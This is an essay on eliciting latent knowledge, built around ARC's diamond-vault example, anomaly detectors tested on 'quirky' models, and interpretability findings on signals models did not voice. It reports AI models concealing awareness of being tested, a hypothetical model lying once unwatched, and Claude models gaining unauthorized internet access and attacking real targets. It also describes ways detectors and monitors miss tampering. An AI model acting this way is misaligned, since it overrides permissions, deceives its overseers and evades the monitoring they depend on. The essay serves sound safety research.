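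If we count only the behaviors that training selected for, we exclude internal activations and the answers of outside readers, but still admit some facts that a model cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing chose a writer's age and native language because those facts can help predict the next word, although developers probably never trained the model to state them. But this limit excludes anything that affects the model only in ways that training never scored, even if the effect is large. It also makes knowledge depend on the model's history. Suppose someone wrote a predictor's weights by hand and they exactly matched those of a trained predictor. The two would behave identically on every input, yet only the trained one would count as knowing about thefts. ARC's mechanistic explanations avoid this problem because they don't depend on where the weights came from.

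Requiring a fact to serve several unrelated outputs follows Evans's idea that a belief is available for many projects. Several outputs also help to establish *which* fact the model represents. ARC has suggested using a camera and a pressure plate under a diamond in a vault for this purpose. Both readings look normal when the diamond is safe, whether the day was quiet or the vault stopped a robber. A robber who tampers with both sensors can produce the same readings when the diamond isn't safe. ARC hopes to identify "the diamond is safe" as the earliest point where the normal causes of the two readings meet.

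Requiring a fact to affect unrelated outputs is too strict a condition for knowledge. The ripping screen, one of ARC's clear cases, might affect only the video. If the video counts as one output, the predictor would not count as knowing about the screen, even though it correctly predicted the rip. If each frame or pixel counts as an output, almost any fact that affects the video passes. The requirement also needs a standard for "unrelated". An insurance claim and a police report are different outputs, but both usually follow from the same theft.

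Judging each behavior separately prevents the cameras from outweighing the insurance claim. The theft unit removes 0.39 of the 0.44 bits of uncertainty about each claim, or about 89%, so an explanation of the claims that may omit 1% still has to include it. ARC's suggestion for the camera and the pressure plate similarly requires the explanation to account for each reading separately on the new input, as well as for their agreement in training. But someone has to decide what counts as one behavior. If it is a single image, the simplest explanation may again include no internal facts. If it is too broad, the explanation again omits rare facts. And if a fact counts as known whenever explaining any one behavior requires it, a researcher can keep dividing behaviors until one does.

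The most cautious option is to say only that the model knows a fact relative to a set of behaviors B. Two researchers who disagree about the insurance predictor may then find that one was explaining its claims and the other its images. Both statements can be correct, and anyone can check them by examining the same outputs. But the owner who asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal has not specified a B. Somebody still has to choose which behaviors matter before we can say whether a reporter that answers "yes" has left out something the predictor knows.

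## Does an unreported, unused fact matter for safety?

The owner of the vault wants to keep the diamond and may not care whether the predictor's record of a theft counts as knowledge. We can therefore ask directly whether anyone is less safe because a model records a fact that it neither uses nor reports.

### A harmful plan has to use its facts

Christiano gave a reason to think such a fact doesn't matter for safety. Replying to the charge of unfalsifiability in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, he called "know" an "intuitive waypoint" that researchers can skip if it introduces too much ambiguity. He wrote that they ultimately care about whether training could produce a model that pursues a coherent and complex plan to tamper with the sensors.

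To hide a theft, an AI has to use the fact that the diamond is gone, by putting a copy on the pedestal and matching it to the original. It would act differently if the diamond were still there, so a good explanation of its actions has to include the theft. The theft unit in the original predictor doesn't affect anything the predictor does, so it doesn't make the predictor more dangerous.

The argument is harder to apply to the SmartVault, where the search, rather than the predictor, picks the plans. Christiano says in the same discussion that the difficulty comes from this search. The search can pick a plan that ends in a theft without representing thefts.

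Even so, the search will not *favor* tampering unless the predictor uses facts about it. Suppose the search compares 1,000 sequences, and 100 of them let a robber swap the diamond for a perfect copy. The original predictor forecasts a diamond for all 1,000, so the search neither favors nor avoids thefts. If it picks at random, the owner has a 10% chance of losing the diamond.

Now suppose the robber takes the diamond in 999 of the sequences but leaves a copy in only nine of them. A predictor that uses its records of the theft and the copy forecasts an empty pedestal for 990 sequences and a diamond for the other ten. The search discards the 990, and nine of the remaining ten end with a fake on the pedestal, so the share of fakes rises from 0.9% of the candidates to 90% of the plans that look good. This is much closer to the danger that ARC set out to prevent, and it arises because the predictor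 uses what it has recorded.

### The owner still loses the diamond

A 10% chance of losing the diamond is a serious risk. An owner who could read the theft unit would eliminate that risk by rejecting the 100 sequences that activate the unit and choosing from the other 900. Reading the unit helps the owner just as much whether or not the predictor uses it.

More training on camera footage would not achieve this. Christiano told Kumar that he was much less worried about predictors that are simply wrong, because developers can correct them by training on the new data. After a perfect swap, the camera records exactly the image the predictor forecast, so the new data contains no errors to correct.

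The owner would face the same 10% risk if the predictor had no theft unit, so the unused record adds no danger of its own. Reading it would be an easy way to remove the existing risk. Eliciting the facts that guide an AI's actions may be enough to rule out that it is deliberately hiding its tampering. But the owner would need more than that to choose plans well, and would want every relevant fact that someone can read reliably, including those the predictor doesn't use.

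### Facts that come into use later

The case for ignoring an unused fact is weaker when the fact is only temporarily unused. The Alignment Research Center post describes a model whose goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. During training, it makes accurate predictions because it concludes that it has to in order to survive. After deployment, it decides that deliberately wrong answers would help a robot rebellion.

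Christiano's reply to Varma, about replacing such a decision with the constant "tell the truth", applies here too. Let s be 1 if the model believes the diamond is safe and 0 if it believes the diamond is gone. Let d be 1 if it decides to tell the truth and 0 if it decides to say "safe" regardless. Its answer, with 1 for "safe", is

a = d × s + (1 − d).

In training, d is always 1, so a = s, and an explanation that fixes d at 1 accounts for every answer. The first time the model covers up a theft, both d and s are 0. The explanation gives 0 but the model answers 1, so the detector flags the answer.

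The detector flags a fact when the model starts using it. Suppose the model learns on Monday that nobody will check its answers after Friday. It represents this fact all week but keeps telling the truth until Saturday, when it covers up a theft. From Monday to Friday d is 1, and the detector finds nothing unusual. Someone who read this representation on Monday could have raised the alarm then, but only if they recognized that it was more worrying than the model's harmless ones.

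Saturday may be soon enough if people can hold back the answer before anyone acts on it. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the case the detector flagged, but admits this may be inadequate when the stakes are high. Even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people may be unable to judge the case correctly.

In a later forum critique of the plan, a former ARC researcher doubts that the detector would flag the answer at all. A model that only pretends to share its developers' goals could always do whatever best helps it gain power. Honest answers served that purpose in training and a false answer serves it on Saturday, so one could say that the model gives both for the same reason. The model might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case d was never constant.

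Defining the usual reason more narrowly would catch the lie but cause more false alarms. In one of the critic's examples, a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the vault's AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never came up in training. ARC had already acknowledged that if nobody attempts a theft in the training scenes, its detector might flag a clever defense just as it would flag a tampered camera.

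In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver gave the example of a drug that cures a cancer for the first time, so there are no earlier cures to provide a normal reason for the patient's recovery. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't have to *be* healthy for the normal reason.

ARC also suggests telling tampering from harmless surprises by removing half of the AI's actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. Half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, whereas the cameras would still agree after half of an honest defense, even if the diamond disappeared. The critic objects that a robber may tamper with the cameras too, and then half a defense would also leave them in disagreement. A perfect swap would probably escape this test, because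 half a swap leaves an empty pedestal, which every camera would show as empty.

### Detectors tested on "quirky" models

ARC has no working version of its detector, but researchers have tested simpler ones that look for statistical outliers. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

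The score is how often a detector rated a question with a "faulty" name as more unusual than one with an ordinary name. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the average score across the detectors for some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
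| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. On sentiment, the average detector did no better than guessing, although both models had clearly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. The low score for Llama on city populations is harder to interpret, because the correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. No detector worked well for every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

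Two kinds of detector in this study correspond to the two views of the theft unit. One kind looked for unusual activations, so it could flag an idle theft unit. The other estimated how much ablating parts of the network would change the output and looked for unusual effects, so it would ignore an idle unit.

Detectors based on activations did somewhat better overall, but some of their success may have come from information that had little to do with the faulty rule. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the task that had only one name of each kind, and Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were responding to the name itself. Detectors based on effects sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors failed completely, so the two kinds seem to detect partly different anomalies. Simply combining them did not improve the results.

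### Can a reporter learn to volunteer idle facts?

Training a reporter looks feasible for a single fact such as the theft. The developers could stage the swaps themselves, so they would know which scenes contained a theft even though the footage didn't show one. A reporter that read the theft unit would do well on these scenes, while a human simulator would do badly because a person who saw only the footage would say the diamond was still there.

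The developers cannot stage every theft that a sophisticated robber or AI might devise, so they still have to hope that the reporter stays honest about the thefts they did not stage. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, which limits how confident the developers can be. The proof compares the goal of telling the truth with that of giving the answer the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators never make a mistake in training, the same answers are best for both goals in every training scene.

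The theorem assumes indifferent training, evaluators who would err somewhere outside that training, and shared variables. It also assumes that the agent is right about whatever it directly observes and that every question is about the value of one variable. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback.

They also prove a stronger result for evaluators who make predictable mistakes *during* training. Suppose the developers label 100 scenes and wrongly mark two swaps as "safe", and the reporter can tell which swaps fool them. An honest reporter matches 98 labels, while one that simulates the evaluators matches all 100, so any agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. The result also requires some technical conditions, such as that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.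 Random mistakes are less harmful, because a reporter that can't predict them may still do best by telling the truth.

In this framework, an agent can believe something without using it, so if the agent's model of the world includes the theft, an honest reporter has to disclose it when asked about the diamond. But honesty applies only to answers, so an honest reporter could still never mention a theft that nobody asked about.

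The owner can partly solve this by asking the same list of questions about every plan, starting with whether the diamond will still be there. A reporter that also reported facts outside the list would need a standard for which ones to include. If it checked for 1,000 kinds of events and wrongly reported each kind in 0.1% of scenes, the owner would get an average of one false report per scene and might soon stop reading the reports.

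An unused record may also become unreliable, since training on images doesn't keep it accurate. The developers could prevent this by letting the reporter's training adjust the predictor as well. The theft unit would then have a use, because a wrong value would make the reporter's answers worse. But a correct report would no longer show that the predictor had recorded the theft before this training, as with other further training.

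### Signals that models did not voice

Developers already look inside their models for facts the models do not mention. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. The card also says the model often recognized that it was being tested and did not always say so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that similar tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

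We can't tell from this whether the unvoiced signals affected what the models did. Steering, or strengthening or weakening a signal inside a running model, can help to find out. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included experiments that inhibited the model's representations of being tested, and Anthropic ran such experiments again for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The main result, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that inhibiting these representations modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations.

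The model's awareness of being tested therefore helped to explain how it responded to some harmful requests, even when it never mentioned that awareness. This matters for safety, since a model that behaves well partly because it recognizes a test may behave worse in ordinary use. But according to the quoted passage, considering whether a request is a test may simply be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same outside tests.

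The limited effects elsewhere are weaker evidence. According to thezvi, steering reduced how often the model said it was in a test but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. As with other incomplete ablations, unchanged behavior could still have depended on the awareness that remained.

### Evidence that the surroundings were real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions while continuing to describe its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning.

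Mythos 5 concluded early in the incident that it was in a simulation, and it tended to interpret whatever it found afterward as part of that simulation. Its reasoning clearly treated new evidence as probably coming from real systems for only about 1% of its actions. But the model could recognize such evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence by itself, they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems.

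Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model had not expressed. It examined 234 actions for which the model's reasoning explicitly called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them (19%), a natural language autoencoder's description of the activations indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated. A second tool found that words such as "probably" were represented slightly more strongly when the model called its surroundings simulated than in comparable text. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence because autoencoders can invent details. The description that the systems were real might also have been the autoencoder's own inference.

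To test whether evidence that the internet was real affected the model's actions, Anthropic edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, adding such evidence raised the share of continuations in which the model said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with its harmful plan about 45% of the time, much as before. The added information had almost no effect on the model's actions, though it clearly changed its statements.

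When the model read a single unambiguous line stating that the system was on the public internet, it never continued with its original way of carrying out the plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model could use the fact that its surroundings were real, but weaker evidence did not make it do so. These experiments changed what the model read, not its internal signals, so they do not show whether the unvoiced doubts had any effect.

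Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, openly recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The model engaged with the target just under 70% of the time, and making the target look more real hardly changed that rate. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly limited to reading information. A more forceful instruction reduced the rate to zero. A reporter that disclosed only that the target was real would have repeated what was already in the model's output and missed the assumption that the model's behavior depended on, that it had permission.

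Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's output. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

The researchers could improve the monitoring without settling that question. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.
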